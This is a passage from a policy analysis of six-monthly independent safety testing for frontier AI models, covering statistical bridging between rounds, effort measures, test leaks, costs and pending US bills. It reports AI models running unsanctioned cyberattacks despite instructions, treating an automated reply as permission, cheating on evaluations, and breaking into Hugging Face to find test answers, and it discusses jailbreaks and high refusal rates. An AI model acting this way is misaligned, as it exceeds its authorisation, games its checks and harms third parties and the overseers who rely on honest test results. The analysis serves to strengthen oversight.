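A bridging test is impossible if the old model no longer exists. METR had estimated horizons for 33 models with its old suite but re-estimated only 14 with the new one. Some of the others were too weak to affect the trend, some would have needed significant changes to the software, and some were no longer publicly available. METR had run two models on the new tasks before their developers withdrew them, but only with the old software.

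A testing rule should therefore include a sentence such as:

> Developers shall keep each covered model available to independent evaluators for at least two further rounds, with the safeguards and settings it had on the market.

The safeguards matter because an old model with this year's filter is a different product from the one testers attacked last year. Companies could reasonably object that old models take up hardware and give thieves another target. But testers would need an old model for only a few weeks per round, and the company could keep it in secure storage the rest of the time. If a model's weights are openly published, testers can keep their own copy.

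Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But an error in the network's router had let the models reach internal services without first breaking in, and AISI plans to correct this in the next version. If a 2027 model fails on the corrected version, the cause could be a weaker model or a harder test. To tell which, AISI will need to run one of the Astra models on that version too.

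Error also accumulates when testers link rounds by comparing consecutive models. If each comparison has a standard error of five percentage points, and the errors are independent, the total change across four comparisons has a standard error of ten points. Testers could reduce this by keeping one reference model for several years and testing it in every round.

### Putting different tests on one scale

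If a regulator has many models and many sets of tests, a statistical model can put them on a single scale. In the simplest version, every model has an ability a and every test has a difficulty d, and the chance that the model passes is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty passes half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e, or about 2.7. For safeguards, a is their strength, d is how hard an attack is to stop, and P is the chance of stopping it.

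The old model in our example links January's tests to July's. It stopped 80% of January's attacks, or odds of 4 to 1, and 65% of July's, or odds of about 1.86 to 1, so its odds were lower in July by a factor of 2.15. The new model stopped 70% of July's attacks, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Multiplying by 2.15 gives it odds of about 5 to 1 of stopping a January attack, so about 17% of January's attacks should get through. The regulator can compare that estimate with the old model's 20% without running the new model on January's tests.

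METR uses a related formula for its time horizons, which we can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a task takes a human expert, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Because human time provides the scale, METR can compare models that never attempted the same tasks. The drawback is that human times are noisy. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

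Both formulas assume that a test that is harder for one model is harder for all of them, which is doubtful for safeguards. For example, a filter against coded messages makes attacks that use them much harder but does nothing about attacks disguised as fiction. Testers should calculate the bridge separately for each type of attack and, if the results differ widely, publish them separately instead of combining them into one score.

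### Measuring effort

Success rates can't distinguish between models that succeed on every attempt. Both Astra models scored 100% on Zero Energy, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

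For safeguards, the natural measure is the number of expert hours before the first success, but this is hard to average when some experts never succeed. Suppose five experts each have up to 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 31 hours, and two run out of time. Averaging only the successes gives about 17 hours, which ignores the two experts who failed. Counting those two as 40 hours gives about 26, which is still too low because both would have needed longer.

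A better estimate divides the total hours worked by the number of successes, which gives 132 ÷ 3, or 44 hours per success. Suppose that in the next round only two of five experts succeed, after 12 and 38 hours, and all five work a total of 170 hours. That is 85 hours per success, so the safeguards appear almost twice as strong. But with only five successes across both rounds, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two estimates runs from roughly 0.3 to 18.

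If nobody succeeds, the testers can still give a lower bound on the average time to a success, using the same arithmetic as for a series of attempts that all fail. After 400 hours without a success, they can rule out an average below about 133 hours (400 ÷ 3) with 95% confidence.

These calculations assume that an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour. In practice, a good attack may take weeks to develop, so fifty people working eight hours each are not equivalent to one person working 400. A report should give the hours for each person. It can also give the median time to success, which doesn't depend on this assumption. In our example, the median was 31 hours in the first round and more than 40 in the second.

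The same caution applies to AISI's best-known effort figures, the ten minutes and seven hours that its experts needed to defeat two systems' biological safeguards. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If each time came from a single successful attack and the constant-chance assumption held, the 95% interval would run from almost no improvement to more than a thousandfold. The safeguards probably did improve a lot, but two measurements are too few to establish that the improvement was about 40-fold.

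### How many runs are enough

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the institute's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, so the success rate appears to have doubled.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time, so the difference between 3 and 6 is very weak evidence on its own that the later version was stronger. AISI does have other evidence, because the later version also completed a second network that the earlier one had failed to complete.

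If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, and closer to 49 with Fisher's stricter test. The numbers grow quickly as the gap narrows:

| True success rates | Runs needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
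| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |

Computing costs needn't prevent this. GPT-6 Astra's median success on Zero Energy cost $429. At that price, 42 runs each of two models would cost about $36,000, less than 1% of a round's $5 million budget.

Small samples also make published results hard to reconcile. GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts according to OpenAI, two according to Digital Watch's account of AISI's first results, and three according to AISI's later post. A model with a true success rate of 20% would get one, two or three successes in ten attempts about 77% of the time, so chance could explain the difference. Different versions or settings could also explain it.

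AISI's test of unsanctioned attacks is a better comparison because it used the same kind of simulation for each model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The article doesn't give the number of runs, but if it was the same for each model, the smallest number that fits Astra's and Sol's percentages is 48. Astra would then have completed 14 attacks and Sol three, a difference that chance would be unlikely to explain (p ≈ 0.006).

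Even so, the test conditions differed slightly between models. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval. OpenAI's own test ranked Astra and Sol the other way round, so even a clear difference between two models may not carry over to another test.

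Testers should also count runs rather than individual actions. In UK AISI's July incident, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, but UK AISI explains that these belonged to a few connected behaviours and mostly came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Counted by run, Mythos 5 broke the rules in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Even those runs weren't independent of each other. METR deals with related test items by resampling whole families of similar tasks when it calculates its margins of error. Testers with 400 attacks based on 40 tricks should likewise resample by trick.

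Running both models on identical tests can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to detect a difference between them. Suppose July's round consists of 400 attacks, of which 140 beat the old model (35%) and 120 beat the new one (30%). If the testers compare only these totals, the p-value is about 0.13. But suppose they compare the results attack by attack and find that 28 attacks beat only the old model and eight beat only the new one. If the models were equally strong and the attacks independent, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in 800.

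AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. This could save a lot of money across dozens of tests, if testers set the stopping rule in advance.

### Leaks and training to the test

Anchors only work if the company hasn't trained its model on them. Test questions can end up in training data without any cheating, because somebody posted them online or because a company kept records of the testers' sessions.

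To look for signs that models had been trained on its public tasks, METR recalculated its horizons without those tasks, which make up roughly 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores were legitimate. Nearly all of the drop came from removing a handful of research tasks that reward optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. METR is probably right, but this case shows that it is hard to tell a leak from a real strength when only a few tasks are involved.

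Testers could more easily tell whether an improvement is real by writing a twin for each anchor, with the same trick and difficulty but different details. Suppose both groups of attacks work 35% of the time on the old model, but on the new model the anchors work 10% of the time and the twins 30%. The company has then probably trained against the anchors without fixing the weakness behind them. If both groups had fallen to 10%, the improvement would probably be real.

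Twins would also help testers check repairs. When an anchor attack works, the testers have to show it to the company, so it is no longer secret. They can keep its twin secret and use it in the retest to check whether the company has fixed the weakness or only blocked one wording. Capability tasks usually don't have to be disclosed, because there is no flaw to repair.

Models can also find the answers themselves. UK AISI reports cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in search of test solutions. Testers should keep the answers on a computer that the model under test can't reach. They should also replace some anchors every round, even without evidence of a leak, but keep enough to link the rounds. A model may also learn to recognise the style of a test without seeing its questions, and twins won't reveal that if they share the style.

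### What every round should publish

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from China, Europe and elsewhere, calls for comparable safety evaluations that others can review, and for verification of safety commitments that people can track over time. Six-monthly testing would need at least a standard table like the one below. The figures are invented and continue the example above, with 100 of July's 400 attacks as anchors.

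| Item | Entry for July |
|---|---|
| Models | New model, exact version and release date; old model, exact version and release date |
| Products and safeguards | Public chat service, with all filters on for both models |
| Tests | 400 attacks: 100 anchors from January and 300 new ones |
| Effort | Five attempts per attack; 400 expert hours, with a separate breakdown by person |
| Scoring | An attack works if any of its five attempts gets a usable answer; the same graders scored both models |
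| Anchors | Old model in January: 20 of 100; old model in July: 21 of 100; new model in July: 17 of 100 |
| New attacks | Old model: 119 of 300; new model: 103 of 300 |
| Attack-by-attack comparison | New model stopped 28 attacks that beat the old one and failed to stop eight that the old one had stopped |
| Expert hours to first success | Median for each model, and the number of experts who never succeeded |
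| Leak check | Results on the anchors' twins, for both models |
| Changes since January | Every change to the tests, tools and scoring, with its estimated effect |

The old model's result on the anchors barely changed between January and July, which suggests that the testers' skill and scoring stayed about the same. The new attacks were much harder to stop than the anchors, and the new model did slightly better than the old one on both. Readers can work all this out from the counts, which would not help an attacker.

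## Whether the case for a six-monthly rule holds

Testers can compare one round with the next if they take enough care, but that alone is no reason for a legislature to require rounds every six months. The case for the rule rests on five claims:

- The risk from leading models changes materially within six months.
- Outsiders find flaws that developers miss.
- Developers repair the flaws that testers report.
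- A fixed date catches problems that triggers miss.
- The gain exceeds the cost and the danger of testing.

### How much changes in six months

METR estimates that the length of tasks leading models can complete grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in six months. Safeguards can also change a lot in that time.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the risk has grown. Models that outscored experts on biology benchmarks gave novices little measurable help in a real laboratory. If safeguards improve faster than capabilities, a new model may even be safer than the old one.

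The argument for the rule doesn't depend on the risk rising. A regulator who relies on January's report in July could tolerate a model that has become dangerous or restrict one whose safeguards now work. The evidence that test reports go out of date within months is good, and much stronger than the evidence that the world becomes more dangerous every six months.

The growth rates also don't establish six months as the right interval. They imply growth by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in three months and 3.3 to 8 in a year. Choosing an interval therefore requires someone to decide how much change between rounds of testing is too much.

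### What outsiders have found

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could test the underlying models.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily than o3 or the Claude models with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at protecting their standing instructions but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many false answers but made them less useful.

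The exercise is decent evidence that a skilled outside team can find weaknesses in models already on sale. It doesn't show that the developers had missed those weaknesses, because OpenAI may already have known how compliant its older models were. Rivals also aren't independent evaluators, since each has a reason to embarrass the other, or to go easy and hope for the same in return.

Two other cases are better evidence on that point. US government testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and AISI saw attacks from GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI's own test had produced none.

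Outsiders have also reviewed developers' written arguments. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it disagreed with parts of the reasoning. A review like this can expose a weak argument but won't find a new jailbreak.

Staff who helped to build a safeguard share assumptions about how people will attack it, and their employer decides which findings to disclose. A developer could object that its own staff know the model better, have more computing power and could find the same flaws if it hired more of them, and that may be true of many flaws. The claim is well supported as long as it means that outsiders find some serious flaws that developers miss, though nobody knows what fraction they find.

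### Whether developers make repairs

OpenAI and Anthropic both repaired flaws that government testers reported in 2025, but both companies had invited the testers in and chose which repairs to publicise. A company forced by law to accept testers may be slower to repair the flaws they report.

The FRONTIER Act sets a weak legal standard, under which a verifier could find a serious flaw and still approve the model because it is very useful. Verifiers judge whether a company has reached "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that this means enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

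Another reason for doubt is that repairs clearly don't remove every flaw, since AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025. Repairs can still make attacks slower and more expensive, which would deter many criminals. That is enough to make testing worthwhile for models that a company hosts, provided the regulator can set repair deadlines. The case for testing mostly fails for models with openly published weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

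### What a fixed date adds

Triggers depend on definitions, which lawmakers find hard to write. Khan (2026) gives an example from computer security in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology of OpenAI's policy proposals. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

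The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models helped to inspire the AI Kill Switch Act, but it seems to fall outside the bill's definition of an incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

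A deadline avoids this problem because anyone can tell when it has passed. But the specimen rule would also have missed the attack, since it covers only models on the market. To catch such cases, a drafter would have to extend the rule to models that companies use internally, as the FRONTIER Act does.

The better argument for a fixed date is that it would cover older models. GPT-4o had been on sale for about a year when Anthropic tested it. The test happened because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it, not because of a new release or incident.

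Critics can fairly reply that a company with several releases a year will have its newest models tested often enough without a fixed schedule. Nobody has tested leading AI models on such a schedule, so nobody has published a case in which a scheduled round found a serious flaw that well-drafted triggers would have missed. This is the least tested of the five claims, but the reasoning behind it is still sound, because a flaw that only a criminal group knows about can't set off a trigger.

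### Cost and danger

Two rounds a year at $5 million each would cost $10 million per developer. Suppose the disaster the rule is meant to prevent would cost $10 billion. The rule would then cover its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points per developer.

Testing can cause harm, as happened when AISI's agents reached real people and companies. Each round also gives someone another chance to steal a model without safeguards. If the rule prevents three disasters per 1,000 developer-years but testing causes one, the net benefit is worth $20 million a year, twice the cost. If testing causes 2.5, the net benefit falls to $5 million, half the cost. Poor containment could therefore weaken the case for the rule more than the testers' fees do.

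In the rule's defence, developers already run their own dangerous tests, so independent tests would add to an existing danger. The added danger is acceptable only if the testing organisations can contain the systems they test.

All these probabilities are guesses. On this calculation, the rule looks worthwhile if you think there is a real chance of a very large disaster and that testers can contain their work. Someone who thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely will reasonably see the rule as an expensive precaution.

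### Are there enough testers?

Suppose ten developers each undergo two rounds of testing a year, and in each round one team spends 20 business days on each of the EU Code's four risks. That comes to 10 × 2 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 team-days a year. At 220 working days a year, this would take about 7.3 full-time teams, or about 44 people if each team has six members, the number that METR and Apollo each sent into a developer.

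The estimate of seven teams, which seems easy for a field with a few dozen organisations to supply, leaves out a lot of work. Developers sell several models, need tests before release and make repairs that somebody must check. If each developer had four full rounds a year, and retests and smaller tests added half as much work again, the total would be 4,800 team-days, enough work for 22 teams. Sending two separate teams each time would require 44.

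Teams also aren't interchangeable. Even the simple version needs nearly two full-time biology teams, and the most demanding one needs 11. Many of the few dozen organisations do other kinds of work, and conflicts of interest would rule some of them out for particular developers. The simple version would also need 40 teams at once if all ten developers had their rounds in the same four weeks.

Representative Josh Gottheimer has used this shortage to argue for government testing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Khan argues more cautiously that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

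Governments would have trouble hiring too. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, for pay that universities can't match, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let the US center pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. At $5 million a round, each year's funding would cover exactly the 20 rounds in our simple sum, but the center would have many other duties to pay for.

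The shortage is a good reason to start with few developers and stagger their testing dates. It is a weaker reason to have no rule, because testing organisations are unlikely to train many more virologists until they know someone will pay for them. But if a legislature covered 300 models at once, it would need 218 teams and mostly get rushed work.

### Costs that fall in the wrong place

Testing costs are a bigger burden for smaller companies. A bill of $10 million a year is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, but 2% for one that earns $500 million. Khan calls the requirements in OpenAI's proposals a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier, since nobody had said where the threshold would be or who would pay.

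Legislators seem to have noticed the burden on smaller firms. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes audits "at least semi-annually" for large frontier developers, which the June draft defined as those with revenues above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act raised the revenue threshold for the six-monthly duty to $5 billion. That protects smaller firms, but a small company can still release a dangerous model. A fund that charges each company a share of its spending would handle this better. At the 0.05% that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, a company spending $1 billion would pay $500,000, and the largest companies would cover the rest of its testing.

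A regular test can also make people feel safer than they are. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, compares private testing firms with the credit rating agencies that took payment from banks selling mortgage securities and gave top grades to bad ones before the financial crisis. He would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation with independent standards and a long tradition of studying how things fail.

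Lorica supports routine stress testing by independent evaluators, which is notable because he is cautious about regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely. His objection is to who pays for the testing, and a public fund that appoints the testers would answer much of it. The rule should also state that a clean report is no defence if the model later causes harm.

The hardest criticism to answer is that testers will concentrate on what they can score. A cyber task is easy to score because the model either gets into the network or doesn't. Khan points out that there is no accepted measure for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Under pressure to report comparable figures twice a year, testers could shift more and more of their time to network attacks and away from risks they don't know how to measure. A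 regulator could reserve a fixed part of each round for open-ended, unscored work, although officials would find it hard to tell whether that time was well spent.

The specimen rule doesn't cover privacy violations, discrimination or fraud, which already affect many people. Hatheway wants independent institutes to examine data bias and threats to reliable information as well as national security. Adding such harms to each round of testing would make the shortage of testers worse, so other laws would probably address them better.

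### Procedural audits and liability as alternatives

A good audit might find the habit that produces flaws, such as managers overruling the safety team before every launch, whereas an attack finds one flaw at a time. OpenAI proposed annual audits of this kind in June 2026. Auditors would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework and whether its internal controls worked.

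Such an audit's main weakness, as Khan points out, is that it tests a company against rules the company wrote for itself. It also doesn't check whether the company has left damaging facts out of its public report. A company with excellent procedures can still sell a model whose filter fails against a new cipher. A legislature therefore has good reason to require both audits and adversarial tests.

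If companies were liable for the harm their models cause, they would have a reason to test as often as was worthwhile, and officials would not need to guess the right interval. Khan thinks liability for severe harms would give the other duties in OpenAI's proposals real consequences, but notes that OpenAI states this liability only as a principle.

For small and medium harms, liability may well do more than scheduled testing. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and a court acts only after people have been hurt. Lorica adds that it is hard to separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the business using it, and that insurers have little history from which to price the risk. Regular independent tests would give courts and insurers some of the evidence they lack.

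### What experts think

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 safety measures. The experts worked in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. About 41% came from universities and 39% from nonprofits, but only six people (8%) came from industry.

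| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would reduce risk, across four risk areas |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |

When Uuk and colleagues also considered which measures experts chose for their preferred combinations, outside audits were among the three that stood out. Incident reporting ranked as the most effective. Almost all the experts (98%) thought outside audits were technically feasible.

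These are opinions about what would work, not measured effects. The experts had to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Those assumptions set aside most of the practical objections to a six-monthly rule. The question was about audits before release, so the answers can't help in choosing an interval. Several of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

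### Where the parties stand

Developers have moved towards mandatory outside checks, though on different terms. OpenAI's June proposals included a compulsory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model, and the company could release it if the government missed its deadline. OpenAI later supported the independent assessments in the FRONTIER Act without endorsing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Khan reports that Anthropic went further in June, proposing a system modelled on aviation safety in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

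Among outside groups, Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act because it would license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods, without fixing one testing method in law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for every frontier developer, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports. Others think testing is far too little, and one group, Irreplaceable, is campaigning to halt all frontier development.

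Many safety groups object less to the outside checks than to the loss of state laws that comes with them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake". The sponsors argue that private verifiers should do the checking because they are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). That is plausible, but an agile verifier can also adjust its checks to please its clients.

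Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. In Congress, the disagreement is mostly over who should do the work:

- Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension.
- Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would let states go further.
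- Representative Pramila Jayapal would make AI companies obtain a public charter, test high-risk systems in government facilities, and have executives certify their safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).
- In November, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She had not yet released the text of a bill.

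Trahan's change could matter a great deal for six-monthly testing because it would let a state pass the specimen rule itself. In early December, AP listed continuous independent evaluation among the leading proposals for the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but found no consensus on what would become law. President Trump still favours "self-policing".

### Four studies that would help

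Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish. The most useful of these would be the detection probability, the chance that one round of testing finds a given flaw.

To measure the detection probability, a trusted third party could plant known flaws in a copy of a model and its safeguards. One flaw might be a phrase that switches off refusals, another a filter that can't read a particular language, and another a tendency to attack one kind of decoy company. Testers would attack the copy as usual, without knowing which flaws had been planted. If they found 20 of 40, the detection probability would be about 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%. It is hard to make planted flaws as difficult to find as natural ones, so the researchers should include several levels of difficulty and report the results for each separately.

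Researchers can also estimate how many flaws testers missed without planting any. Two teams attack the same model without communicating, and the researchers compare the flaws they find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the flaws, there are 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 in total. The teams found 16 different flaws between them, so they missed about four.

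That estimate is too low if both teams find the same easy flaws. Suppose a model has ten easy flaws, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each of which a team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team would find about 11 flaws, with about eight in common. The formula would give a total of about 15, when the true number is 30. The teams would think they had missed about one flaw when they had missed about 16. Using teams with different training and methods would reduce this error but not remove it.

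The most direct study would randomly assign models to different testing intervals. A regulator could test some every three months, some every six and some every twelve, while keeping pre-release tests and triggers for all of them. After two years, a separate team would attack every model with the same effort and count the serious flaws still open. Counting the flaws found along the way would be misleading, because testers on shorter schedules would find more even if just as many remained.

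With only ten developers, chance could easily hide any effect of more frequent testing. If one group of developers had 30 open flaws and an equally large group had 20, a gap at least that big would arise about 20% of the time even if testing frequency made no difference. It would help to use a staged design, in which every developer starts with yearly rounds and moves to shorter intervals at a random time. Researchers could then compare each developer with its own past.

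The cheapest study would use past releases. Researchers would record when each serious flaw appeared, when somebody found it and when it first caused harm, then compare those dates with hypothetical testing calendars that start on many different days. Fable 5 came under export controls three days after its release, so a six-monthly calendar with a random start would have had less than a 2% chance of beginning a round within those three days. If a flaw stayed open for four months, the chance of a round starting in that time would have been 67% under a six-monthly calendar and 33% under a yearly one, though testers might still have missed the flaw.

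Such a study can include only flaws that someone eventually found, and companies hold most of the records of the relevant dates. A regulator with the power to demand those records could begin the study at once.

The table shows which results would favour each interval. For the two detection studies, it uses the simple delay formula and assumes that the regulator wants testers to find a flaw, on average, within about nine months of its appearing.

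| Study | Three months | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | A round finds about 30% | A round finds about 50% | A round finds about 80% |
| Two blind teams, finding 12 and 10 flaws | About three in common | About six in common | About nine in common |
| Random or staged intervals | Clearly fewer open flaws than with six months | Clearly fewer than with twelve months, and about as few as with three | About as few as with shorter intervals |
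| Replay of past releases | Most flaws first cause harm three to six months after they appear | Six to twelve months after | More than a year after |

If the detection probability were 30%, a regulator should look for better testers before requiring more frequent rounds. If most flaws caused harm within weeks of a release, none of the three intervals would help much, and the money should go into testing before release.
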